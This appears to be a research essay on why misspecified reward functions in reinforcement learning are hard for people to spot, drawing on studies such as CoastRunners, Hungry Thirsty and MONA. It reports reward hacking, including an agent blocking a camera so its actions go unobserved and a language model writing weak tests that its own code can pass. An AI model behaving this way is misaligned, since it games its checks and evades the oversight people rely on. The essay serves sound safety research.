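# Which properties of a task make misspecified rewards hard for humans to spot

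## What a misspecified reward is and what it takes to spot one

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software acts, a scoring rule called the reward function turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the software so that the numbers tend to rise. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, to steer balloons through the atmosphere and to control the plasma in fusion reactors, and AI companies use it to teach language models mathematics and programming. People have to write the reward function, or train another model to supply it, and they can get it wrong. Until somebody notices the mistake, training continues and produces a system that is very good at the wrong thing.

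Misspecified rewards are easier to spot in some tasks than in others. Features that might make them harder to spot include rewards that add up over a long time, records too long to read through, delayed consequences, a vast number of possible situations, rare events, unfamiliar surroundings, and quantities that no one can observe. Reward misspecification has a fairly exact definition.

### A robot that cleans a house

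*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the basics with a robot that tidies a home. A state is the condition of the house at one moment, including where the robot stands, where the mugs are and which cabinets are open. The state space is the set of all possible states. When the robot takes an action, such as lifting a mug, the dynamics of the environment (the rules by which actions change the state) determine whether the mug ends up in the sink or breaks. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action, perhaps plus one for a mug in the sink and minus five for a broken one. Training changes the robot's policy, which is the rule by which it chooses actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the policy.

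The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return, and the number of steps in the sum is the horizon. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ^*t* for some γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a point earned ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as a point earned now. A policy's overall score is its average return across many runs, and the training algorithm searches for policies that score higher.

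The true objective is what the designers want achieved, whether or not anyone has written it down. For a cleaning robot, it is a clean house with everything where it belongs. If the reward function is based on how little clutter is *visible*, the robot can get full reward by shoving things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

A misspecified reward is a reward function that scores some behaviour higher than other behaviour that better serves the true objective. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward because of such a fault but fails to achieve the true objective.

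Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, shrink the house to three rooms so that the arithmetic fits on a line. The true objective counts a clean attic, a clean bedroom and a clean kitchen at one point each. If the reward function pays only for the attic, then cleaning the attic alone earns 1, while cleaning both other rooms earns 0 and leaves the house in a better condition. The ranking is backwards. If the reward function pays for the attic and the bedroom and omits the kitchen, no such reversal exists, provided the robot simply cleans or skips each room: no plan earns more while leaving fewer rooms clean. (The kitchen may well stay dirty. The reward is incomplete, but it never ranks a worse house above a better one.)

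Even this limited reassurance no longer holds if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic earns half a point and leaves one and a half rooms clean, on average. A robot that cleans only the attic earns a full point for one clean room. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, across all policies, including randomised ones, a reward function avoids every reversal only if it ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two treats all policies as equal. Taken literally, this means almost every reward function written for a real task is misspecified.

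Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that standard too strict and start from ordinary behaviour. They count a reward function as a reasonable stand-in for the true objective if the two correlate over the states and actions that some existing policy visits, such as a policy that drives a car roughly as people do. By their definition, reward hacking has occurred when training on the stand-in produces a policy that does worse on the true objective than the one the designers started from. This partly explains why competent people miss these errors. Designers write a reward function with familiar behaviour in mind, so it works when they check it against that behaviour, and the errors appear in behaviour that nobody has produced yet.

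### Three ways to get a reward wrong

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts misspecified rewards into three kinds and illustrates each with the example of a city trying to improve its traffic.

Misweighting means that the reward function includes all the right factors but gives them the wrong relative weights. Suppose the city cares about commute times and also about hard acceleration, which raises carbon emissions. If the reward function includes both but gives acceleration too little weight, optimizing it will make commutes slightly shorter and add a lot of carbon emissions.

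In an ontological misspecification, the reward function measures the right concept by the wrong quantity. Most people would treat long commutes and low average speed as interchangeable measures of congestion, but where a side road joins a highway, average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. Suppose nineteen cars are on the highway and one is waiting to merge (the numbers are invented). If the nineteen slow to 90 km/h and let the last car in at that speed, the average speed is 90 km/h. If they drive at 100 km/h and the last car never moves, the average is 95 km/h. Pan and colleagues trained a controller to maximise average speed in a simulation of such a junction. The larger versions of the controller raised the average speed by holding their own cars still on the ramp, which made the average commute longer.

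A reward function has the wrong scope when it measures over the wrong area or period. For example, a city that can't afford sensors on every street might monitor speed only on highways. A system trained on those readings can push congestion onto local streets.

The three kinds of misspecification are hard to spot for different reasons. Misweighting leaves every term in place, so the reader needs a sense of how large the weights should be. With a wrong ontology, the term used seems to mean the same thing as the intended one. With wrong scope, the reward function leaves out the local streets, and the reader has to think of them unprompted.

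Some errors don't fit any of them well. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The mistake was an assumption about the simulator's physics that nobody had written down, in the reward function or elsewhere.

### Reading, watching and checking the score

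A reviewer, meaning anyone who looks for misspecified rewards, can examine the reward function as written, the behaviour it produces, and the resulting scores or other outcomes. In the best-known case of reward hacking, how easily a reviewer can spot the error depends heavily on which of these they examine.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training a system on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the point is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The trained boat circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It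 caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

This reward function looks fine when read by itself. Giving points for targets along a route seems equivalent to giving points for following the route, and Krakovna and colleagues class them as a shaping reward, an extra reward along the way that makes a task easier to learn. The reward fails because of the game's dynamics, which make the targets reappear, and its map, which puts three of them close together in a lagoon. Dharna and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without considering its environment, and suspect that a slightly different layout would have prevented the circling.

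The score was misleading, because a reviewer who saw only the scoreboard would have concluded that the system outperformed people. A separate measure of outcomes, such as whether the boat ever finished the race, would have revealed the problem immediately. Someone watching the boat would have needed no expertise to spot it. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalls that Amodei said "I love this boat!" when he found the behaviour.

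Research on self-driving cars suggests that reviewers should read reward functions as well as watch the behaviour they produce. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took reward functions from published papers and applied a test that needs no car or simulator. They compared a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking spot. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return. In an invented example, a reward function gives one point for every ten metres of progress and subtracts 100 points for a collision. A car that crashes halfway through a ten-kilometre journey earns 500 points for progress and loses 100, for a return of 400, while the parked car gets 0.

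The two reward functions that passed did badly on a finer test, which measures how often a car can crash before the reward function scores driving lower than staying parked. None of the nine, one of which came from a racing game, required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US.

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their reward functions had used trial and error, watching the trained system drive and tuning the numbers until its behavior satisfied them. Knox and colleagues suspect that this process removes blatant loopholes. The loopholes that survive are probably those the trained cars never exploited, but milder ones can survive even when the cars do exploit them. One racing system kept to the middle of the track because its reward function rewarded that, so it never took the best line through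 a bend, and a casual viewer might not notice anything wrong. For such cases, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating the return of the observed run and the return of the same run with the bad habit edited out. If the run with the bad habit has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole.

### Exposure, visibility, recognition

Reviewers can miss an error at three points, and it pays to keep them apart. Exposure is the condition that the error shows up somewhere in the material the reviewer examines. Visibility is the condition that, where it shows up, it leaves a trace the reviewer can perceive. Recognition is the condition that the reviewer, having perceived the trace, judges it to be an error. Each presupposes the one before, so the probabilities multiply:

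P(detection) = P(exposure) × P(visibility, given exposure) × P(recognition, given visibility)

This follows from the definitions, so it is a bookkeeping device rather than an empirical law. It can't predict anything until someone puts measured numbers into it, but it forces people to make more specific claims. Anyone who thinks a property of a task hides errors should be able to name the factor that property lowers.

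Suppose the robot that hides clutter does so in one run out of twenty, and a reviewer watches recordings of ten runs. The chance that it hides clutter in at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The camera is fixed and has an even chance of covering the cabinet the robot uses, so visibility is 0.5. A reviewer who sees the robot put a toy in a kitchen cabinet might mistake this for tidying. If the chance of recognizing it as hiding is 0.8, the probability of detection is 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16.

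Watching fifty runs raises exposure to 0.92 and detection to 0.37. Watching more runs cannot raise detection above 0.40, because the camera and the reviewer's judgement set that limit. Improving one factor can also make another worse. If fifty recordings bore the reviewer so much that recognition falls to 0.3, detection drops to about 0.14, which is lower than with ten recordings.

For anyone watching, CoastRunners scores near 1 on all three counts. The boat circled for as long as it ran, the circling filled the screen, and everybody knows what a race is. For someone who only read the scoring rule, exposure was close to zero, because the error arose from how the rule combined with a map that the rule does not mention. In the driving rewards, the formula stated the collision penalty, but a reader had to do a little multiplication to see that it was too small.

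Clark sees no difference between the boat and a language model trained on some reward that correlates with being helpful. The comparison is fair as an account of how the failure arises, but it misleads as a guide to spotting it, because a flattering answer has no sign of failure as obvious as the boat catching fire. The same issue of Clark's newsletter summarises an experiment by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in which people rated the responses of sycophantic models about 9 percent higher in quality than those of models that did not flatter them. The flattery was on the screen in front of them, but they did not recognise it as a problem.

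### Hard to spot, likely to be exploited, harmful

A system will not necessarily exploit a reward error that people would struggle to find. Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards for their experiments, and only five led to policies that did worse by the true objective. Skalse and colleagues also warn that a reversal is far from a guarantee of hacking, since training may never come across the behaviour in question. Their definition counts reversals in both directions, including excellent behaviour that the reward function underrates. They think it very unlikely, for example, that a robot learning to wash dishes will solve climate change on the way.

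If no policy exploits an error in the reward function, the error never appears in behaviour, and a reviewer can find it only by reading the function or calculating what it rewards. A later system may still exploit the error. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong training algorithm can find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification where a weaker one finds something close to what the designers intended. Good behaviour from last year's system is therefore poor evidence that the reward function is correct.

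How much harm a misspecified reward does is a separate question from how hard it is to spot. The boat fully exploited its reward function in plain view but did no damage, and Clark and Amodei called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in the context of a video game. YouTube's heavy reliance on watch time, which Pan and colleagues cite as a misspecified proxy for users' well-being, made users less satisfied with the service. If a cleaning robot put the teaspoons with the forks for ten years and nobody noticed, the fault in its reward function would be very hard to spot but hardly worth finding.

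## Rewards that add up over long horizons

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 5 points for putting a dirty mug in the sink, 1 point for every step it spends holding one, and nothing while its hands are empty (the numbers are invented). Each reward looks sensible on its own, since a mug in the sink is better than a mug on its way there, which is better than no mug at all. But if the mugs are ten steps from the sink, a round trip takes ten steps to the sink, one to put the mug down and ten back. It earns 15 points in 21 steps, or 0.71 per step, while a robot that picks up a mug and then stands still earns 1 point per step. If the mugs are only two steps away, a round trip earns 7 points in 5 steps, or 1.4 per step, so the robot earns more by taking mugs to the sink.

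The rewards are the same in both kitchens, but each policy divides its time differently among the states. Leaving discounting aside, the return of a policy is

G = Σ N(s) · r(s)

where the sum runs over all states, r(s) is the reward for state s, and N(s) is the number of steps the policy spends there. The designer writes down r. The policy and the dynamics determine N, which appears nowhere in the reward function, so anyone who reads the function has to work it out. With a horizon of one step this wouldn't matter, because a sensible ranking of states would also be a sensible ranking of policies. Over many steps, a small reward that the robot can collect constantly may outweigh a large one that it can collect only now and then.

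### Hungry Thirsty

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well people with training cope with this. They used a gridworld (a simulated board of squares) called Hungry Thirsty, which has food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food, and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. A run lasts 200 steps, and the true objective is to spend as many of them as possible not hungry.

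The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, and fed and not thirsty. The true objective rewards the agent only for being fed, so it is (0, 0, 1, 1). The participants knew this objective, and every available algorithm could learn from it unchanged. Even so, 97 percent of them added rewards or penalties meant to guide the agent toward it.

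The 30 participants came from four US research universities: one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a training algorithm and its settings, thinking aloud while an experimenter took notes. They had to train at least three agents, and the ten people whose final agents did best would get a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with a six-by-six grid, so Booth and colleagues shrank it to four by four for the other 18.

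The researchers judged each submitted reward function using value iteration, a method that calculates the best policy from the full rules of the environment. They checked whether the best policy under the participant's reward function kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy under the true objective. Because they did not rely on the agent that the participant had trained, bad luck in training did not affect the result.

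With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions (83 percent) passed. Only 14 (47 percent) passed when food and water were as far apart as the grid allowed. On the larger grid, where that distance was 16 steps, 4 of 12 passed, and on the smaller one, where it was nine, 10 of 18 did. The groups are small, so the difference between the grids could be due to chance. The difference between the layouts is harder to attribute to chance because the same reward functions were tested in both. At least 11 people wrote four numbers that passed with food and water in adjacent corners but failed when they were far apart.

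The transcripts suggest a reason. Most participants (83 percent) set their numbers by comparing how good the states were. P25, for example, gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, which they considered the best state, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, which they considered the worst. P25 also judged it better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, and gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under that reward function is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Only 30 percent of participants ever mentioned how rewards accumulate or how often the agent would visit a state.

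Booth and colleagues conclude that people wrote invalid reward functions mainly because they neglected how rewards accumulate, but their percentages alone can't establish this. Only five people did not judge the states one by one, yet 14 wrote valid reward functions, so at least nine people judged states one by one and still got a valid result. Judging states separately often works, which may be why trained people keep doing it.

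### One participant's reward, by hand

Participant P23 submitted the reward function (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0). The numbers look reasonable, with a small penalty when both needs are unmet, half a point when one is met, and a full point when both are met. According to Booth and colleagues, the function is valid when food and water are in adjacent corners but not when they are in opposite corners. A rough calculation on the smaller grid shows why.

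The two policies that matter are staying at the water and commuting between the water and the food. An agent that stays drinks at every step, so it is always hungry but never thirsty and earns 0.5 per step. An agent that commutes drinks, walks *d* steps to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back. A thirsty agent can't eat, so if it gets thirsty on the way to the food, it walks back, drinks and tries again.

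A successful trip begins with *d* steps at 0.5 each. With thirst arriving one step in ten, the agent then eats for ten steps on average, nine of them worth 1.0 and the last, when thirst arrives, worth 0.5. The walk back costs 0.05 per step, and the drink at the end earns 0.5. Altogether, the trip earns 0.45*d* + 10 points in 2*d* + 11 steps. If thirst strikes after *i* steps instead, the failed trip takes 2*i* + 1 steps and earns 0.45*i* − 0.05 points. The agent reaches the food without getting thirsty with probability 0.9^*d*. Weighting each kind of trip by its probability gives these averages:

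| | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the food without thirst | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Steps per trip | 13.7 | 17.1 |
| Reward per trip | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Reward per step, commuting | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Reward per step, staying at the water | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Steps fed out of 200, commuting | 106 | 45 |
| Steps fed out of 200, staying at the water | 0 | 0 |

Commuting earns more than staying at the water when the walk is three steps, but less when it is nine, even though an agent that stays at the water never eats. Failed trips account for much of the difference at nine steps. If every trip succeeded, commuting would earn 0.48 per step, nearly the same as staying. A reader who considered the length of the walk but forgot about thirst along the way could easily conclude that the reward function was fine, or nearly so.

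The calculation uses long-run averages, so it ignores discounting, the agent's starting position and the cut-off at 200 steps. It also assumes that the agent never becomes thirsty on a step when it drinks, and that a meal still counts if the agent becomes thirsty on the same step. The second assumption is probably too generous. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, computed that the best policy keeps the agent fed for about 96 of 200 steps in one layout with food and water in adjacent corners, compared with 106 in the table. If a meal doesn't count when the agent becomes thirsty on the same step, the estimate falls to 96, and commuting earns 0.59 per step at a distance of three steps and 0.37 at nine. If the agent can also become thirsty while drinking, staying at the water earns about 0.45 per step. None of this changes which policy earns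 the most at either distance.

By the same arithmetic, if P23's other three numbers are fixed, the reward for being hungry but not thirsty has to stay below roughly 0.6 when the food is three steps away and below roughly 0.3 when it is nine. P23's value of 0.5 is just under the first limit and over the second. People can't find these limits by considering whether quenched thirst is "worth half a point", because the limits depend on the distance to the food and the rate at which thirst arrives.

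P23 knew about this trap, and said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect rewards at the water rather than look for food. Yet the reward function P23 submitted contains such a reward. Understanding the trap was not enough to work out whether a particular reward was small enough to avoid it.

Longer horizons may not always hide more errors. Runs lasted 200 steps in every layout, and Booth and colleagues did not test whether people made more mistakes on longer runs. A shorter horizon does not remove the trap either. If the discount factor is 0.5, a trip to food three steps away loses about 0.15 discounted points to thirst on the way and gains only about 0.07 from eating, so an agent maximising P23's reward function would stay at the water even in the easy layout.

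Booth and colleagues varied the discount factor in a separate experiment with no human participants. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed over the course of training. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The rankings partly reflect how quickly the agents learned, not only whether a reward function was right. Still, they suggest that a reader who doesn't know the discount factor can learn little from a reward function's four numbers about how well an agent will do.

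### Paying for the means

In Hungry Thirsty, quenching thirst is useful only because it allows the agent to eat. P23 and P25 both rewarded it for its own sake, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, examine how badly this kind of mistake can turn out. They distinguish a state's reward, which reflects what people want for its own sake, from its value, which also counts the rewards that can be expected to follow if the agent acts as well as possible from there. (Strictly, they count rewards relative to the long-run average.) A reward function conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

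(1 − β) · r + β · V

where r is the true reward, V is the value, and β is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The larger β is, the more the reward function treats means as ends.

Their main example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there indefinitely or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward M, and then return to the common state. The best policy always moves on, and the worst one goes to the intermediate state and stays there, receiving −1 per step.

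Suppose the goal is worth 1,000 and ε is 0.01. The policy that always moves on earns a true reward of about 9.8 per step. Now suppose a designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 50, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, because the agent has to pass through it. Under this reward function, always moving on earns about 10.3 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 50. Training that maximises this reward will produce the worst possible policy. Any reward for the intermediate state above about 9.9, or 1 percent of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

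Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the degree of conflation β is, the worst policy becomes the best one under the conflated reward function if M is large enough and ε is small enough. When β is 0.1, for example, an ε below about 0.033 and an M above 900 are sufficient. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect two of its features to cause trouble elsewhere: a state with a high reward that the agent can't visit often, and a state with a high value that the agent can visit often but whose true reward is well below average.

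Hungry Thirsty has both features when the food is far away. The agent can seldom eat, but it can drink at any time. Drinking earns nothing under the true objective, but it is a necessary step towards eating. The first feature also explains why distance mattered so much in the experiment. Moving the food further away makes meals rarer while the water stays just as easy to use, so a reward for not being thirsty that did no harm at three steps can determine the agent's behaviour at nine.

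The mistake can also arise when nobody sets the reward values by hand. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Someone comparing two clips of a cleaning robot might prefer the one in which it picks up a mug, because the mug will probably end up in the sink. The standard method assumes that people choose the clip that contains more reward. Marklund and colleagues consider people who instead take into account where each clip leads. They prove that if each comparison is between single steps from the same starting state, the comparisons link all the states, and there is enough data, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. This reward function is wrong even though each choice was reasonable, so a reviewer who checked the choices one at a time would find nothing to correct.

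In earlier research on Atari games with learned rewards, an agent was trained to play Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward model gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Getting the key would have ended the level and stopped the rewards. As with the boat in CoastRunners, anyone who watched would have seen that something was wrong. Unlike multi-step reward hacking, where each action may look harmless on its own, this behavior didn't require a clever plan.

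Designers can reward progress without creating this problem. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a bonus that equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any score the designer assigns to each state. If Φ is higher when the robot holds a mug, the robot gains a bonus for picking one up and loses about as much when it puts one down. Standing still with the mug earns a small penalty. Over a run that never ends, the discounted bonuses cancel out except for a term that depends only on the starting state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that such bonuses leave the ranking of all policies unchanged, provided the policies start from the same distribution of states.

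This suggests that anyone reading a reward function can check it by finding a loop that brings the agent back to where it started and adding up the bonuses along it. A loop fails the check if the total is positive. The boat's loop in the lagoon would fail, and so would the simplest loop in P23's reward function, which is taking one more drink at the water.

### Why totals are hard to judge

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) found in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?* that many educated people can't add up a stream of gains and losses. They showed 173 graduate students, most with degrees in technical subjects, a graph of how many people entered and left a department store during each minute of a half-hour. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96 percent) and left (95 percent), but only 44 percent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when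 it was emptiest.

The first of those harder questions requires no arithmetic. The store fills up while more people are entering than leaving, so it is fullest when the two lines cross. The most common wrong answer, given by 29 percent of the students, was the minute when arrivals most exceeded departures. These students assumed that the total peaks when its rate of change does, which Cronin and colleagues call the correlation heuristic.

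In another experiment, the store started empty, and each minute ten people entered and five left. The researchers asked 37 undergraduates to write down how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. Nearly half got it wrong, and most of those wrote the change in each minute (5, 5, 5, 5, 5) instead of the total (5, 10, 15, 20, 25). Someone who judges a reward function by the reward in each state, rather than by the total over time, makes a similar mistake.

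Cronin and colleagues tested whether the errors came from the way the task was presented or from a lack of time or motivation. They cut the amount of data, replaced the lines with bars, tables or text, and changed the store to a bathtub or a pair of cars, but none of these changes made a clear difference. They also gave one group of 32 undergraduates up to an hour, told them which answers were wrong, and let them leave as soon as all their answers were right. On the first attempt, 16 percent found when the store was fullest and 13 percent when it was emptiest, no better than a group without the incentive. After six attempts the figures were 81 and 84 percent, and the rest never found the correct answers.

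Other researchers blame the way the problems are presented. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design* reports an experiment with 277 people aged 18 to 75, in which about 80 percent found the right answer when the problem was presented only in words. Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen, in *On the importance of behavioral operational research*, got opposite results depending on how they described the situation, phrased the questions and used graphs.

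The format can't be the whole explanation, though. Cronin and colleagues also listed the arrivals and departures for 12 minutes in a written paragraph, and fewer than half of the participants answered either of the harder questions correctly. Brockhaus and Sedlmeier (2018), in *Iconic signs and stock flow performance*, replaced a line graph of births and deaths with rows of babies and coffins, and solution rates did not change. Probably some ways of asking the question lead people to add things up and others don't, and changing the graphics isn't enough to turn one kind into the other.

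Either explanation would also make reward functions hard to judge. A general weakness in reasoning about totals would apply here too. If the format caused the errors, a list of rewards by state is a poor format, since it shows only the amount gained per step. The task is also harder than the one the students had, because their graph showed how many people entered and left, whereas the reader of a reward function must first work out how many steps each policy will spend in each state. The comparison has limits. Nobody in these studies looked at a reward function, and people trained in reinforcement learning know that returns are sums, although P23 shows that they can still get the number wrong.

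### Hurried designers or poor reviewers?

Hungry Thirsty may be weak evidence about how well people spot errors, because the participants had an hour to design a reward function and choose an algorithm at the same time. They weren't asked to find errors in a finished reward function. Perhaps a reviewer with an afternoon to do that would have caught most of these mistakes.

The participants also did some reviewing. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and half of them changed their numbers at least once because they thought they had found an error. One participant thought about how the penalty for being hungry and thirsty would accumulate, and realised it was too large because the agent would incur it all the way back to the water.

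Testing could also mislead them. The software chose new corners for the food and water every time a participant trained an agent. If it chose all pairs of corners equally often, a reward function tested only once had two chances in three of meeting an easy layout. (Inverse reward design, a method for training agents, starts from a similar observation and treats the written reward function only as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind.)

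Muslimani and colleagues came much closer to testing review on its own. They gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, many taken from Booth and colleagues' data, and asked which would better serve an expert's preferences. The participants did not have to choose an algorithm or set any numbers. They could consult the expert's ranking of 12 sample runs, with video clips.

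One pair of reward functions differed only in the reward for being hungry but not thirsty, which was 0 in one and 1.5 in the other. Both gave −5 for being hungry and thirsty, 3.25 for being fed but thirsty, and 5 for being fed and not thirsty. Across many training runs, agents trained with the 0 were fed for about 32 of 200 steps on average, while agents trained with the 1.5 were fed for about one.

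Given only the reward functions and the sample runs, the practitioners chose the better function 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Six of the 11 did no better than chance. One participant complained that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Extra time didn't seem to help. Six people spent longer on these choices than on similar ones where they had assistance, and still did worse.

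The assistance was a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. For each pair of sample runs, it adds up the rewards in each run and compares the order of the totals with the expert's ranking. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four runs make six pairs, so a reward function that reverses one of them scores (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. When practitioners had the scores, they chose correctly 93 percent of the time. This fits the idea that addition was the obstacle, but it doesn't prove it. They could also have chosen correctly just by picking the reward function with the higher score.

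A follow-up study suggests that having the totals isn't enough. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft between two flags. They could adjust the weights until they were satisfied. All of them saw the return of each sample run, updated after every change, so they didn't have to add up the rewards themselves. Six of them also saw the alignment score.

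The researchers then trained agents on the final reward functions. The agents landed on the pad 63 percent of the time for participants who had the score and 20 percent of the time for the five who didn't. Both figures are very uncertain because the groups were so small. The average and spread reported for the five match what one complete success and four complete failures would produce. These five had the totals and as many tries as they wanted (participants without the score made about 50 adjustments on average), but most of them apparently still ended up with a reward function that didn't work.

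The objection is therefore right about the 53 percent of participants in Hungry Thirsty whose reward functions failed in at least one layout. They were designing under time pressure, so the figure doesn't measure the share of errors that reviewers miss. But the objection is wrong to suggest that the difficulty goes away when people only have to review. The evidence that it persists is thin, coming from 11 people and one gridworld, but Knox and colleagues found similar errors in published self-driving rewards, whose designers presumably had more than an hour.

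Participants in the alignment score experiments never watched an agent trained on the reward function they were judging. Watching one would have helped a great deal in Hungry Thirsty, because an agent that stands at the water for 200 steps is hard to misread. Training an agent took Booth and colleagues between 3 and 11 minutes, even with the slower algorithms. A reviewer who watched an agent trained on P23's reward function would have spotted the fault when the food and water were in opposite corners, but not when they were side by side.

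## Multi-step failures and records too long to check

For a person judging an agent's behaviour, the relevant length is that of the record, meaning everything they would have to read or watch, not the horizon over which the agent collects reward. An agent that stands at the water for 200 steps has a long horizon, but a person can see what it is doing without watching every step. A language model that answers one question about a story acts only once, so there are no later rewards to add up, yet checking the answer may mean reading the whole story.

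A long horizon mainly makes mistakes harder to spot for people reading the reward function. People reviewing the behaviour can miss mistakes in a long record because they may run out of time or stop paying attention. Both problems occur when a system spreads a bad plan over several steps, none of which looks wrong by itself.

### Steps that look harmless one at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy earns a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps. That return requires at least two of those steps together, and none of them is enough alone. A step lasts until the system receives a reward or some response it can react to, so it may be a single click or a whole page of code.

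One of their examples is a small gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent gets a point for each box in the hole, loses 0.01 for each step, and has to stop as soon as the camera detects a box entering the hole. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn two points instead of one. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so the agent benefits only if it goes on to push both boxes in.

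The definition, taken literally, also covers the boat in CoastRunners, because no single target accounts for its score. But the difficult cases are those where an early step looks fine and changes how much reward a later step can earn.

Farquhar and colleagues give three reasons why longer tasks are harder to oversee. An early action can interfere with the means of checking later ones, as when the agent blocks the camera. The number of possible plans also grows: with ten options at each step, there are 100 two-step plans and 100,000 five-step plans. And a system that takes many steps can reach situations unlike any that people have experienced, where they can't tell good actions from bad ones. (Top Go players took one of AlphaGo's best moves, Move 37, for a blunder.)

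Tampering makes failures harder to see, and unfamiliar situations make them harder to recognize. The growing number of possible plans mostly affects people who try to foresee what a system might do, because a reviewer with a finished record has only one plan to judge. None of these reasons concerns how much a reviewer must read, and all of them are arguments rather than measurements. In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah list as a key assumption that single actions are easier to evaluate than long trajectories.

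More steps could also make a hack easier to catch. If each of 26 steps independently had a 5 percent chance of revealing the hack, a reviewer would catch it 74 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a single step. This applies when a system keeps repeating a visible mistake. But if the hack shows only in how two steps combine, a reviewer who judges each step on its own will miss it, however many steps there are. Checking every pair of steps is much more work, since 26 steps make 325 pairs and 52 steps make 1,326.

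### Ten copies of the same test

Farquhar and colleagues built a coding task in which ordinary reinforcement learning produces a hack of this kind. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash worked on a simple programming problem in two steps.

First the model wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return. Another copy of the model scored each test, giving it a full point if the input was legitimate and the expected output was right, and 0.3 if only one of those was true. The score did not depend on whether the tests covered the range of inputs the program would have to handle.

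Then the model wrote the program. Its reward for this step was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. The researchers measured the true objective by running the programs on separate good tests that played no part in the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because otherwise it would have been too good at these problems for training to improve it. They believe this instruction affected how the model explored and learned, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the hack but gives little evidence of how often it would.

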